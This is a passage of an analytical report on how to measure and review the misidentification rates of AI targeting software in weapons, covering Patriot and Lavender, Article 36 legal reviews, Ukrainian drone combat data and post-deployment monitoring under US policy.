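During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile crews mistakenly shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18. The system's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The crews were supervising a largely automatic system rather than approving targets from a list, but the inquiries dealt with the same problem of people trusting a machine's classification.

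Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the Royal Air Force inquiry found the immediate cause of the Tornado's loss was that the Patriot battery misidentified it as a missile. The inquiry also found contributory factors, including a failure of the Tornado's identification equipment, which should have answered an electronic query by identifying the aircraft as friendly. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the equipment had seemed to the Tornado's crew to be working normally, and that the British report also criticised Patriot's classification criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training.

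The Defense Science Board wrote that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the incidents. It identified three weaknesses: unreliable electronic identification, poor sharing of information between air defence systems, and a way of operating Patriot that didn't suit the conditions. The Army had trained operators to trust the software, which made sense for a heavy missile attack but not for a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control.

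In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the Army Research Laboratory, Hawley (2007) quotes the Army's inquiry, which called Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Hawley blamed automation bias, but traced it to years of decisions by designers, trainers and commanders. A news story in the AI Incident Database reports that Central Command found "no disciplinary action was warranted" over the F/A-18.

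Earlier tests of people and machine together had revealed the danger, but the Army didn't make enough use of the results. Hawley says a series of operational tests showed Patriot misclassifying aircraft, but developers did not fully correct the faults and the information never reached operator training. Philip Coyle, who ran the Pentagon's operational test office from 1994 to 2001, told CBS News that soldiers operating Patriot in trials with real aircraft would have shot down friendly planes if they had been firing real missiles.

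Giving operators more control doesn't always prevent mistakes. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. A test should therefore also include cases where the software correctly identifies an object as civilian but other information makes it look hostile.

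### Lavender and the strikes on Iran

The most widely discussed recent case is Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly nominated people in Gaza as suspected militants. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported allegations that about 10 per cent of its nominations were wrong and that officers often spent only seconds checking each one. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts examined targets independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, think the claim that checks lasted only seconds was probably incorrect. They attribute how Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept.

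Even if the 10 per cent figure is right, it is the error rate for Lavender's nominations, not for the strikes. Nobody has published how often the officers caught a wrong nomination, so outsiders can't calculate how many approvals were wrong. Lavender searched intelligence databases for people, so its error rate would also reveal little about software that detects vehicles in images.

O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American and Israeli forces, with help from Maven, struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours in the war that began on 28 February 2026. Former officials told him that the people operating such systems may be unable to keep up. The number of strikes doesn't prove this, because 20 reviewers each working one 12-hour shift would have about 14 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. To judge how thorough the checks were, an outsider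 would need to know how many people reviewed the targets and how long they took.

On the first day, an American strike hit a girls' school in Minab. Members of Congress demanded the Pentagon's findings in July, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry on 23 October, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). By then, a UN mission had reported 157 deaths and said there were grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Bloomberg had reported that Maven recommended the site as a target, and the retired general David Petraeus had said he believed a person made the final decision.

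*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report in which officials involved in the review said that outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike. The headline is overstated, because the Pentagon has not published a finding that blames AI. The public record doesn't establish whether the software made an error, whether anyone checked its recommendation or how long a check took.

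If the reports of outdated images are correct, an analyst who checked the nomination against the same images would have had little chance of catching the mistake. Testers could reproduce this by giving operators an old image of a building whose use has since changed, with a newer image available elsewhere in the system. They could then record how many operators look for the newer image before approving the strike.

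## Misidentification evidence in legal reviews of new weapons

Test results for the software and its operators should also go to the lawyers who decide whether a country may use the weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires each member state to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". The duty starts when a state studies the weapon and continues through development, purchase and adoption. Because the article covers "some" circumstances, a lawyer can approve the launcher-hunting munition for use in a desert but not in a town.

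### Who reviews weapons

More than 170 states belong to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) cites a 2019 count of fewer than 20 countries known to review new weapons. The true number may be higher because states often keep their reviews secret.

The United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I. It set up its own review procedure in 1974, three years before the protocol existed, and Pentagon policy still requires reviews. It denies that Article 36 has become customary law, which can bind states that never joined a treaty. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand 2006), written for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives good reasons to review weapons even without a treaty obligation. Every state is already forbidden to use illegal weapons, and an early review can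 keep it from spending years developing one. Buchan argues that the Geneva Conventions oblige all states to review weapons before fielding them, though not during development.

The Department of Defense requires legal reviews even for semi-autonomous weapons, which are exempt from the directive's two senior reviews. For a weapon that only nominates targets, the reviewing lawyer may therefore be the only person outside the normal acquisition process who asks about misidentification.

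Published national procedures differ in who decides and what reviewers can demand. According to Lawand, the Swedish government appoints a delegation that includes weapons researchers and a foreign ministry lawyer. The delegation can ask a programme to change a weapon's design, limit how troops use it or consider a different weapon. The Netherlands has had an advisory committee since 1978, and Australia assigned reviews to the head of its defence force's legal service. Britain does its own review even when another country's forces already use the equipment, according to Buchan. The Netherlands and Switzerland jointly told UN experts in 2017 that the review of a missile has to consider its targeting sensor.

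Lawand recommends that reviewers have the power to order tests. US Army rules gave Army lawyers this power by requiring developers to run experiments at their request. Without this power, a lawyer who notices that nobody tested a munition on fuel tankers can only approve the weapon without that evidence or withhold approval.

### What the reviewer decides about distinction

The principle of distinction requires armed forces to distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only military targets. The protocol bans weapons that their users cannot direct at a specific military objective. Few weapons would fail that test everywhere, since even a weapon with poor recognition software would not harm civilians in an area without any. It is harder for the reviewer to identify the circumstances in which the weapon's normal or expected use would break the rule.

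Reviewers don't have to consider every possible misuse. If a munition is meant for open desert, a commander who releases it over a market against orders is misusing it. But an enemy will predictably use decoys, so a sensible reviewer would treat them as part of expected use.

A legal review of a rifle can concentrate on the bullet because the soldier distinguishes combatants from civilians. In an autonomous munition, the software makes that distinction, so its false report probability is a property of the weapon. Lawand's guide already lists the "accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism" among the things reviewers should examine, with failure rates as an example. For recognition software, accuracy has to include the choice of object as well as the aim. Otherwise, a munition that mistakes a milk tanker for a military target and lands within a metre of it would count as very accurate.

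Article 36 doesn't set an acceptable error rate. One misidentification in a trial doesn't make a weapon illegal. An attack can still be illegal even if the weapon's error rate is low, so the commander still has to judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

A reviewer can attach conditions to a weapon's use. Buchan imagines an uncrewed vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer could give commanders a checklist that limits the vehicle to the first set of conditions. The reviewer can write this checklist only if the testers reported results for each condition.

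Software outside the weapon may also need a legal review. Article 36 covers "means" of warfare as well as weapons. Buchan argues that this includes Lavender, the Israeli system that flagged people as suspected militants, because it informs targeting even though people make the final decisions. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so such software on an analyst's computer could fall outside both American legal review and Directive 3000.09.

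### What to ask for

A reviewer who receives only a statement that the software is "98 per cent accurate" cannot apply any of these rules. The file should contain at least the following:

| Evidence | What the reviewer should find |
|---|---|
| Intended places and targets | The regions and target types, with estimates of how many civilian objects each region contains |
| Error per civilian class | For each class, how many different objects the testers used and how many the software misidentified |
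| Confidence bounds | The highest error rate still compatible with each result, counting independent encounters rather than images |
| Conditions not tested | Weather, seasons, viewing angles, coverings and kinds of object missing from the trials |
| Operator results | The share of false nominations that operators approved at a realistic pace |
| Limits on use | The area, time and surroundings to which the results apply, in terms a commander can follow |
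| Triggers for a new review | Changes to the software, sensor, targets, region or enemy tactics, and new evidence of errors |

Developers have the least reason to volunteer the list of untested conditions, so the reviewer should ask for it first.

The file is especially important for a country that buys its weapons abroad. Lawand stresses that the buyer can't rely on the manufacturer's view of a weapon's legality or on another state's review, and should obtain all the relevant data before signing. Even an accurate and thorough file may not fit the buyer's needs. If the seller tested the munition on American pickups and school buses, the buyer can learn little from the results about how often it would mistake three-wheeled taxis for targets.

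The timing of the review also affects the evidence. *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sanders and Copeland, 2020) concludes that the traditional method of review is not enough for autonomous weapons, partly because lawyers need to be more involved in study and development. If a lawyer asks testers to include ambulances in the trials while they are still planning them, the request may add a few days of flying, but after the trials it could mean hiring the range, aircraft and crews again.

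### One test file and two answers

Suppose a programme wants approval for a munition that can attack either missile boats at sea or missile launchers in a town. Its test file, which is invented here, covers captive flights over both:

| Civilian object | Different objects encountered | Misidentified | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing vessels | 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
| Cargo ships | 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
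| Ferries | 300 | 0 | 1% |
| Cars and vans | 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
| Lorries | 600 | 6 | 2% |
| Buses | 60 | 0 | 5% |
| Ambulances and fire engines | 0 | – | None |

The pooled false report probability is 6 in 9,960, or 0.06 per cent, and a summary page would probably show that figure for both uses.

At sea, the munition would search 100 square kilometres of open water and encounter an average of two fishing vessels or cargo ships. Even if the true error rate were as high as the bound of 0.1 per cent, it would attack one of these vessels in only about 1 search in 500. The reviewer could reasonably approve this use, with conditions. The bound for ferries is ten times higher and each ferry carries many passengers, so the munition should not be used near ferry routes or harbours. The file has no hospital ships, which are too few for a large test, so planners would have to keep the munition away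 from their known positions. The approval would cover only the weather and sea conditions in the trials.

In the town, the munition would search only 5 square kilometres, but that area contains 50 lorries and 1,000 cars and vans. At the measured error rate of 1 per cent for lorries, a munition that found no real launcher would have a 39 per cent chance of attacking a lorry. The clean result for cars doesn't help much. It gives the same bound on the error rate as the result for fishing vessels, but with 1,000 cars in the area, an error rate of 0.1 per cent would produce an average of one false declaration per search. The file also has too few buses and no emergency vehicles.

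The reviewer should not approve the weapon for use in the town. It would be hard to argue that commanders could direct a weapon with a 39 per cent chance of attacking a lorry at a specific military objective there, although no treaty defines that chance as too high. The programme might propose having an operator approve each target instead. That could work, but the file has no results from tests with operators, so the reviewer would have to ask for a new test.

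Approval for use at sea could also lapse. If the enemy started disguising missile boats as trawlers and developers retrained the software to find them, the record of 3,000 encounters with fishing vessels without a misidentification would no longer apply to the retrained weapon.

### Whether review can cope with learning systems

One view is that the existing duty to review new weapons is adequate if reviewers get good evidence. Buchan argues that Article 36, properly interpreted, can guide commanders on using AI lawfully, and Copeland has proposed a method for doing this. As the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* describes it, lawyers would first tell designers what the law requires, then determine whether the finished weapon is legal, and monitor it during use.

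The opposing view, much of which Buchan sets out, is that some systems are too unpredictable for any review. Developers often can't explain why a neural network gives a particular answer, so a good test record "may be more luck than judgement". Training data may be biased or incomplete. An enemy can alter a school bus's appearance so that the software mistakes it for a military vehicle. Some commentators call weapons that continue to learn after their review "unpredictable by design", because their behaviour can change in ways that nobody tested.

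If software rejects 3,000 different fishing vessels as targets, chance is a poor explanation, and the upper bound of 0.1 per cent on its misidentification rate holds even if no one understands how the network works. But the result may not hold on another coast if the software has learned to recognise the local harbour behind the vessels.

Weapons that keep learning in service pose a more serious problem, because test results describe only the version tested. A reviewer can deal with this by approving a weapon only if its software stays fixed between reviews. Article 36 reviews would then remain workable for most of the systems in question, but developers who insisted on continuous learning could hardly provide evidence of a weapon's future error rate.

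Buchan argues that developers must convince reviewers that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, reviewers may have to restrict it to defensive use, stable surroundings or direct human control, or reject it altogether. But each state reviews its own weapons, usually in private, and another state could approve the same system on weaker evidence.

Lawyers also disagree about when a modified weapon needs another review. Australia's 2024 guide extends the review of autonomous weapons throughout their time in service. Britain's published practice calls for another review after any change in a system's use or capability. Buchan thinks continuous review goes further than Article 36 requires, and would limit the duty to material changes, which would not include making a drone lighter to save fuel.

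Retraining is harder to classify. Lawand's guide offers a more practical rule here, which is to repeat the review when new evidence about the weapon's performance appears. Testers could rerun a sealed test after each update and tell the lawyer about any civilian class with worse results.

### The UN talks

In 2001, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, urged all states to carry out reviews like those in Article 36. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons under the convention since 2013, and the guiding principles its members adopted in 2019 repeat the duty to determine whether a new weapon is legal. The principles also call for risk assessment during design, testing and deployment, but do not specify how much testing is enough.

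Much of the recent work on legal review has been voluntary. Six countries, including Australia, Britain and the United States, proposed good practices for legal reviews in 2022, and France has suggested that states exchange information about their review procedures. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) reports on a meeting in Geneva that March, the third Australia had convened, where government experts described how their countries review autonomous weapons. Sharing procedures is useful, but it doesn't let one country check the error rates on which another based its approval.

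A group of government experts adopted its report on possible rules for lethal autonomous weapons on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Automated Decision Research reported in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) that more than 70 states supported the group's draft as a basis for negotiations. Human Rights Watch said in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not fully reflect the progress made but was a good enough start. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the report created no new legal obligations, even in paragraphs that use the word "must".

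On 21 November, the treaty's members agreed to start work on rules. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that they aim to finish by 2028 and that opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel weakened the agreement. Most states wanted binding rules, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), but the members did not decide whether the rules would be binding.

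The expert group's *Rolling text* (2025) describes an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. If the drafters keep that wording, the rules would probably not cover software that only nominates targets, even though it can also misidentify them. A state that wanted evidence of the software's error rate would then have to demand it in its own legal review.

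## Combat use in Ukraine as test evidence

A manufacturer that has to show a weapon's error rate may offer the weapon's combat record from Ukraine instead of test results. Such a record can show that a drone usually reaches the object someone chose. It is much weaker evidence that the object was a military target, because of how the drones work and how units film and report their strikes.

### How terminal guidance works

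Pilots steer most small attack drones by radio while watching video from the drone's camera. Russian forces protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that block the signal within about 200 to 300 metres, so a pilot may lose control of the drone just before impact. This account comes from CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers.

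Terminal guidance, also called last-mile navigation, steers a drone over the final stretch to its target. The pilot finds a target, puts a cursor on it and flips a switch while the drone is still outside the jammer's range. In one system CSIS saw, one algorithm then follows the object from frame to frame while another flies the drone towards it, with or without a radio link. *In Ukraine, a New Arsenal of Killer A.I. Drones Is Being Born* (Chivers, 2025) describes the Underdog module, whose locking range grew from 400 to 2,000 metres. Its Ukrainian maker, NORDA Dynamics, had supplied more than 50,000 by the end of 2025.

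Software like this doesn't have to identify what it follows, so it can chase a milk tanker as well as a missile launcher. It makes no target declaration, so it has no false report probability. The pilot can still choose the wrong object, and the software can lose the right one and switch to something beside it. In a field exercise that Chivers watched, a drone repeatedly chased a lone car in daylight. There was no other traffic and there were no parked cars nearby, so the exercise could not have revealed a tendency to switch objects.

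Some drones also have target recognition. The Bumblebee, supplied by a venture led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, draws green squares around possible targets, often before the pilot has spotted them, but the pilot still has to designate one. A Ukrainian soldier quoted in Мартищенко's *«Знайшов – уразив»* said the AI can detect a target from a kilometre away, when the operator may not see it at all. An operator approving an object at that distance can hardly check the software's choice.

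### Who picks the target

By late 2026 there was public evidence of three arrangements, with very different amounts of support:

| Who chooses | Ukraine | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| An operator chooses the object | In daily use | In use since 2023 |
| An operator chooses the place and software chooses the object | Described by a manufacturer | Three deaths in July 2026, according to Ukrainian investigators |
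| Software searches an area and chooses the object | One manufacturer's account of a 2024 trial | Reports of attacks by V2U drones in 2025 |

The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* dates Russia's use of machine vision to the Lancet-3 drone in 2023 and says that drones in mid-2025 still relied on people to distinguish targets. A programmer in Ukraine's National Guard called the current stage "task-level autonomy" in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*.

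The second arrangement suits long-range attacks. The Ukrainian company X-Drone trains software to fly to a place such as a seaport, then recognise and hit a fuel tank, warship or parked aircraft there. Its founder told Chivers that Ukrainian units had received more than 30,000 of its AI-enhanced weapons by late 2025, though that total doesn't show how many chose their own targets.

The best-documented Russian case is an attack on a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that operators sent a small Molniya drone to the station, where it was to choose its exact target, most likely propane tanks. It hit a wall and killed three civilians. Investigators found a small Nvidia computer and no antennas in drone wreckage from these attacks, and said that the code listed propane tanks among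 the targets. Nvidia confirmed the type of computer from photographs of two other drones. The missing antennas are good evidence that no pilot was steering, but the account of how the drone chose its target depends on Ukrainian officials' description of the code.

An expert told Kramer that the July deaths would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025) describes earlier attacks on groups of people, including at markets, by a drone that searched for its own targets. An AI wrote that summary, so it is only weak evidence of earlier deaths.

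On the Ukrainian side, the owner of a drone company said that in 2024 its drones had killed Russian soldiers without human direction, in what the company called "Terminator Mode". Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the claim as unconfirmed. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said Ukraine is testing self-targeting systems in Crimea. It adds that no deaths from them had been reported.

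The Hornet, a larger Ukrainian attack drone, has an optical system for detecting, tracking and engaging targets autonomously. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said Ukraine had used more than 10,000 in three months, but it is unclear from the total how often a person chose the target first.

### Published hit rates

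CSIS reports that guidance raises the share of successful strikes from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. Several people in Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on these figures, but the study doesn't give the number of flights. It also reports that highly skilled pilots succeed 30–50 per cent of the time without guidance. Kirichenko (2025) uses that higher range as the baseline and puts accuracy with AI at around 80 per cent. Guidance multiplies the hit rate by anything from 1.4 to 8, depending on which pilots are used for comparison.

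The Bumblebee's sales pamphlet claims a direct-hit rate of over 70 per cent, according to Chivers. But technicians, including a captain who integrates new technology into Ukraine's Khartia Brigade, told Chivers that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. Both claims could be true if guidance helps most under jamming or with inexperienced pilots. Nobody assigned missions at random, so the published rates can't show whether AI guidance or skilled human control is more accurate. Khartia saves its Bumblebees for important missions, and the early ones flew only by day because they had no night cameras.

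The definition of a hit is also generous. Operators told CSIS they expect a drone to strike within a "reasonable impact radius", which means hitting any part of the tank or trench.

The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* describes a more formal test in 2026. Drones from seven companies each had to fly two kilometres, acquire a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot's help. A company passed if its drone hit the target at least twice in three attempts, and six passed. If p is the true hit rate, the chance of passing is 3p² − 2p³. That is 84 per cent for a drone that hits 75 per cent of the time, so six passes out of seven fit the figure from CSIS. But if every drone hit only 60 per cent of the time, at least six would still pass in nearly a quarter of such tests.

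The ministry mentioned no other vehicles on the course, so a drone that attacked anything moving could have passed. It also reported that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. It did not give the number of attempts, so the increase shows wider use rather than better accuracy.

### Why a hit rate is not an identification rate

A hit means that the drone reached the object the pilot chose, even if it was the wrong target. If pilots choose a civilian vehicle in 8 of 100 attacks, a hit rate of 15 per cent results in an average of 1.2 hits on civilian vehicles. Guidance that raises the hit rate to 75 per cent increases that average to 6, although civilian vehicles still account for 8 per cent of all hits.

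A miss doesn't imply a misidentification either. According to The Insider, the Zaporizhzhia drone failed to get round a building near the petrol station, so its operators could have logged a miss even though its software may have recognised a propane tank as its developers intended. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming at civilian objects such as pumps and tanks. The software's error rate would not reveal this targeting of civilian objects, because the fault lies in what people trained the software to attack.

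Even when a hit is filmed, its result can be unclear. Chivers describes a Bumblebee striking a warehouse where a Ukrainian crew believed a Russian drone team was hiding. Another drone filmed the explosion, but it was unclear whether the strike had harmed any Russian soldiers.

Ukraine's defence ministry says systems trained on the country's battlefield archive analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help identify about 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time, according to *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026). The 70 per cent figure at best resembles a correct report probability, and it does not include the number of tractors and vans that the systems also flagged.

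### How Ukraine gathers and shares its data

Since 2022 Ukraine has collected combat statistics and millions of hours of drone footage, according to OODA Loop's *Ukraine to share wartime combat data with allies to help train AI*. It gives developers access through two main platforms, and firms can also bring hardware to the country:

| Scheme | What it offers | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Brave1 Dataroom | Visual and thermal images, especially of aerial targets | More than 100 Ukrainian companies by mid-2026 |
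| Avengers Labs | Millions of labelled frames from combat flights | Ukrainian firms and foreign partners |
| Test in Ukraine | Trials in conditions close to combat, with comments from frontline users | Foreign developers |

*Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, explains that the Dataroom, which the ministry and the American company Palantir helped create, concentrates on intercepting attack drones. It is therefore a poor place to test whether software mistakes lorries for launchers. The ministry's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom* says that companies must pass a security check before they can use it to train, test and validate their models. CEPA's *Ukraine's World-Beating Combat Library Opens for Business* describes the hardware trials.

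The Ukrainian cabinet approved foreign partners' access to combat data in March 2026, and Britain became the first partner in August. *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that up to 12 British firms can train models on five million frames while the data stays on the platform. Keeping the data there protects secrets, but an outside reviewer would need Ukraine's permission to check the labels.

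The five million frames also amount to far fewer independent samples, because frames from one flight show many of the same objects. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine allows partners to train AI on real battlefield data* (2026) puts the number of flights in the archive in the tens of thousands. Companies that train and test on the same archive need to split it by flight, place and date. Its published contents include tanks, artillery, air defence systems and infantry, all of which a weapon might be meant to attack. A tester would also need to know how many objects it contains that a weapon should not attack, such as buses and ambulances.

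Ukraine also rewards units for strikes. Units upload video to claim points, which they can spend on drones and other equipment. More valuable targets earn more points.

### Biases in combat footage

Terminal guidance is most useful when the radio link fails, but the drone also stops sending video then. Sometimes a second drone films the impact. AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports a "Terminator Mode" trial with no video link and quotes the owner as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed".

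Missing video can leave the error rate almost unknown. If reviewers have clear footage of 600 strikes out of 1,000 and find 6 on civilian objects, the rate in the footage is 1 per cent. Across all 1,000 strikes, it could be from 0.6 to 40.6 per cent. The true figure is probably far below the top of that range, but someone would have to investigate a random sample of the other 400 strikes to show this.

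The filmed strikes are also flawed evidence because the unit that chose the target usually supplies the first description of it, so one mistake can produce both a wrong attack and a wrong label. The points scheme gives units a reason to submit their best footage and to describe a doubtful vehicle as a military one. Independent reviewers can reject false claims, but they can't review strikes that nobody submitted, such as one on a civilian van.

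Many front-line areas also have few civilians left, which makes precision look high. Software that labels 80 per cent of military vehicles and 10 per cent of civilian ones as targets has a precision of 99 per cent where 95 per cent of vehicles are military. In a town where 5 per cent of vehicles are military, the same software's precision is 30 per cent.

### What units would have to record

To calculate a misidentification rate, testers would need records of what the software left alone as well as what it attacked:

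| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Every object the camera passed, or a random sample | A false report probability for each kind of civilian object |
| Every declaration, including those the operator rejected | Separate error rates for the software and for the two together |
| Software version, threshold and distance | Results that apply to a particular configuration |
| A label from someone outside the unit, using later evidence | A check on the unit's own description |
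| Every launch, including drones that vanished | An estimate of how much the footage leaves out |

Attack drones are a poor source for the first two records because they destroy themselves and often lose contact. Reconnaissance drones usually come back, and developers could run the targeting software silently on their footage. If the software made no false declarations on a random sample of 3,000 different civilian vehicles, that would support an upper bound of 0.1 per cent on its false-declaration rate for similar traffic. Ukraine has enough video to attempt this, with more than 100,000 feeds a month going through its systems, but labelling the vehicles reliably would be the main expense.

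Unexploded drones can also provide evidence. The computers in the Russian drones were not encrypted, so investigators could read the terrain images and target types. Such wreckage can explain one attack, but it doesn't show how many objects other drones ignored.

### The case for testing in combat

In Ukraine, weapons face an opponent with more reason to defeat them than any on a test range. Both armies use inflatable tanks, false artillery positions and camouflage, and crews cover their vehicles with nets and cages. Ukrainian engineers respond by retraining their software on recent footage. These conditions come closer to the adaptive adversary in Directive 3000.09 than anything a range team is likely to stage.

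Combat has also exposed faults that peacetime requirements did not cover. The American company Skydio designed its X2 reconnaissance drone around US military requirements from the early 2010s, when jamming was a minor concern. In Ukraine, Russian jammers caused communication failures and cut the drone's range. Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 while developing a replacement that changes frequency to avoid jamming, according to CSIS.

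Developers can correct faults quickly during combat trials. When the Bumblebee drone was tested in combat, pilots told engineers what failed, and developers sent software updates to the brigades. The drones first attacked fixed positions, then stopped a moving lorry in January 2025. By April they could hit an armoured vehicle with a jammer and protective covering, and the second of two strikes immobilised it.

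These were failures to fly, track or hit, which a pilot notices at once. If the software labels a civilian van as military and the drone destroys it, the pilot may report a success, and the developers won't learn of the error. Frequent updates also leave less evidence about each version, since error-free results from last week's software may not apply to this week's.

### Testing on people

Combat use tests a weapon on people who have not agreed to take part, who may include civilians, wounded soldiers and soldiers trying to surrender. The CSIS study opens with a Russian prisoner's account of seeing only drones until the moment of surrender. A drone that hunts infantry without a radio link would have to recognise a surrender by itself, and its hit rate does not measure whether it can. Peter Asaro of the Stop Killer Robots campaign told Chivers that letting machines select targets is "a moral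 line that should not be crossed".

Ukraine's defenders can make a strong case in reply that they need the weapons now and would otherwise use something else. Kramer relays an argument that AI-guided weapons could be safer than shells and unguided bombs, which cannot detect what they will hit. That would justify using a drone with an uncertain error rate if the alternative is worse. It is a weaker justification for a foreign company to expose people in Ukraine to a prototype mainly to collect data for another market.

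Releasing systems in stages, as companies do with driverless cars, reduces this problem. The American company Shield AI, for example, tested its V-BAT reconnaissance drone against seven jammers on a Ukrainian range before flying it over contested territory.

### Using the results elsewhere

Britain is considering using data from Ukraine's Avengers Labs for "decision support and target identification functions", according to Rozouvan (2026), in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*. The images should help software recognise Russian vehicles as they look in this war, with damage and added cages and nets. They could also be used to test whether the software still works on video degraded by jamming.

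Evidence about false reports is less likely to carry over. Even if Britain faced the same Russian tanks in Estonia or Norway, the lorries, farm machinery and snow cover would be different, and far more civilians might still be there. Project Maven's scores fell sharply when the background changed from desert to greenery, so results from Ukrainian fields may not hold elsewhere. A British tester could use the combat record to estimate how often the software misses Russian armour, but to estimate false reports would still have to fly the sensor over civilian traffic in the places where British forces expect to fight.

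## Monitoring error rates after deployment

Once a weapon is in service, the traffic, the enemy's tricks and the software all change, so its error rate may no longer match the one measured in tests.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires after fielding

The Department of Defense's directive spreads the work after fielding among several offices:

| Duty | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| Set standards for collecting data and monitoring weapons in service | The operational test office |
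| Collect data and retest the weapon after changes | The service that owns the weapon, as the operational test office directs |
| Watch for changes in design or surroundings that call for more tests | The owning service, with the operational test office and the under secretary for research and engineering |
| Have a system for noticing changes in surroundings, data inputs and use that could cause failures | The programme, before senior officials approve fielding |

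The last duty applies only to weapons that need senior review, but the others also cover semi-autonomous weapons.

After an update, testers have to check that "critical safety features", which the directive doesn't define, still work. The operational test office can order extra tests if the update creates a new operating state, such as a new search mode, or changes how the weapon moves between states. Retraining the recognition software could change which lorries the weapon attacks while leaving those states unchanged. The general duty to retest changes would still apply, but the programme could more easily argue that a short test was enough.

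The directive does not require anyone to estimate how often a weapon misidentifies targets in service. The data collection also depends on instructions from the operational test office, which lost much of its staff in 2025.

### The proposed incident repository

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence act for fiscal 2027 would create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to Arms Control Today. The near misses could be especially useful. If the repository counted it as a near miss when a system nominated a school bus as a target and the operator rejected it, testers could learn about the fault before anyone died.

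The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), a bill published by the Office of Senator Kelly, would require weapons to record operators' actions and target selection data, but only as far as practicable. A munition that destroys itself would have to transmit its records before impact, which jamming could prevent.

MeriTalk reported that the House Armed Services Committee's bill has its own programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Mondaq's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* describes the subcommittee draft, in which incidents include events where an AI system could foreseeably cause unintended harm, and vulnerabilities include any systemic issue that could create safety risks. A tendency to mistake fuel tankers for launchers would arguably count as a vulnerability even before it led to a wrong attack.

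Neither proposal had become law by late October. Senate Democrats blocked the Senate bill in July over the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). The House passed its version 216 to 212 on 22 July. POGO (2026), a government watchdog, wrote in September that House and Senate negotiators might work from the Senate committee's text without a vote by the full Senate. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put safeguards in the act (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, 2026).

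Like crash reports for driverless cars, either list could reveal a fault, but could not be used to calculate an error rate unless it also counted attacks and the objects the weapon left alone.

### Why field data are one-sided

Almost nobody inspects a lorry that the munition flew past, so field data can give the weapon's precision but not its false report probability.

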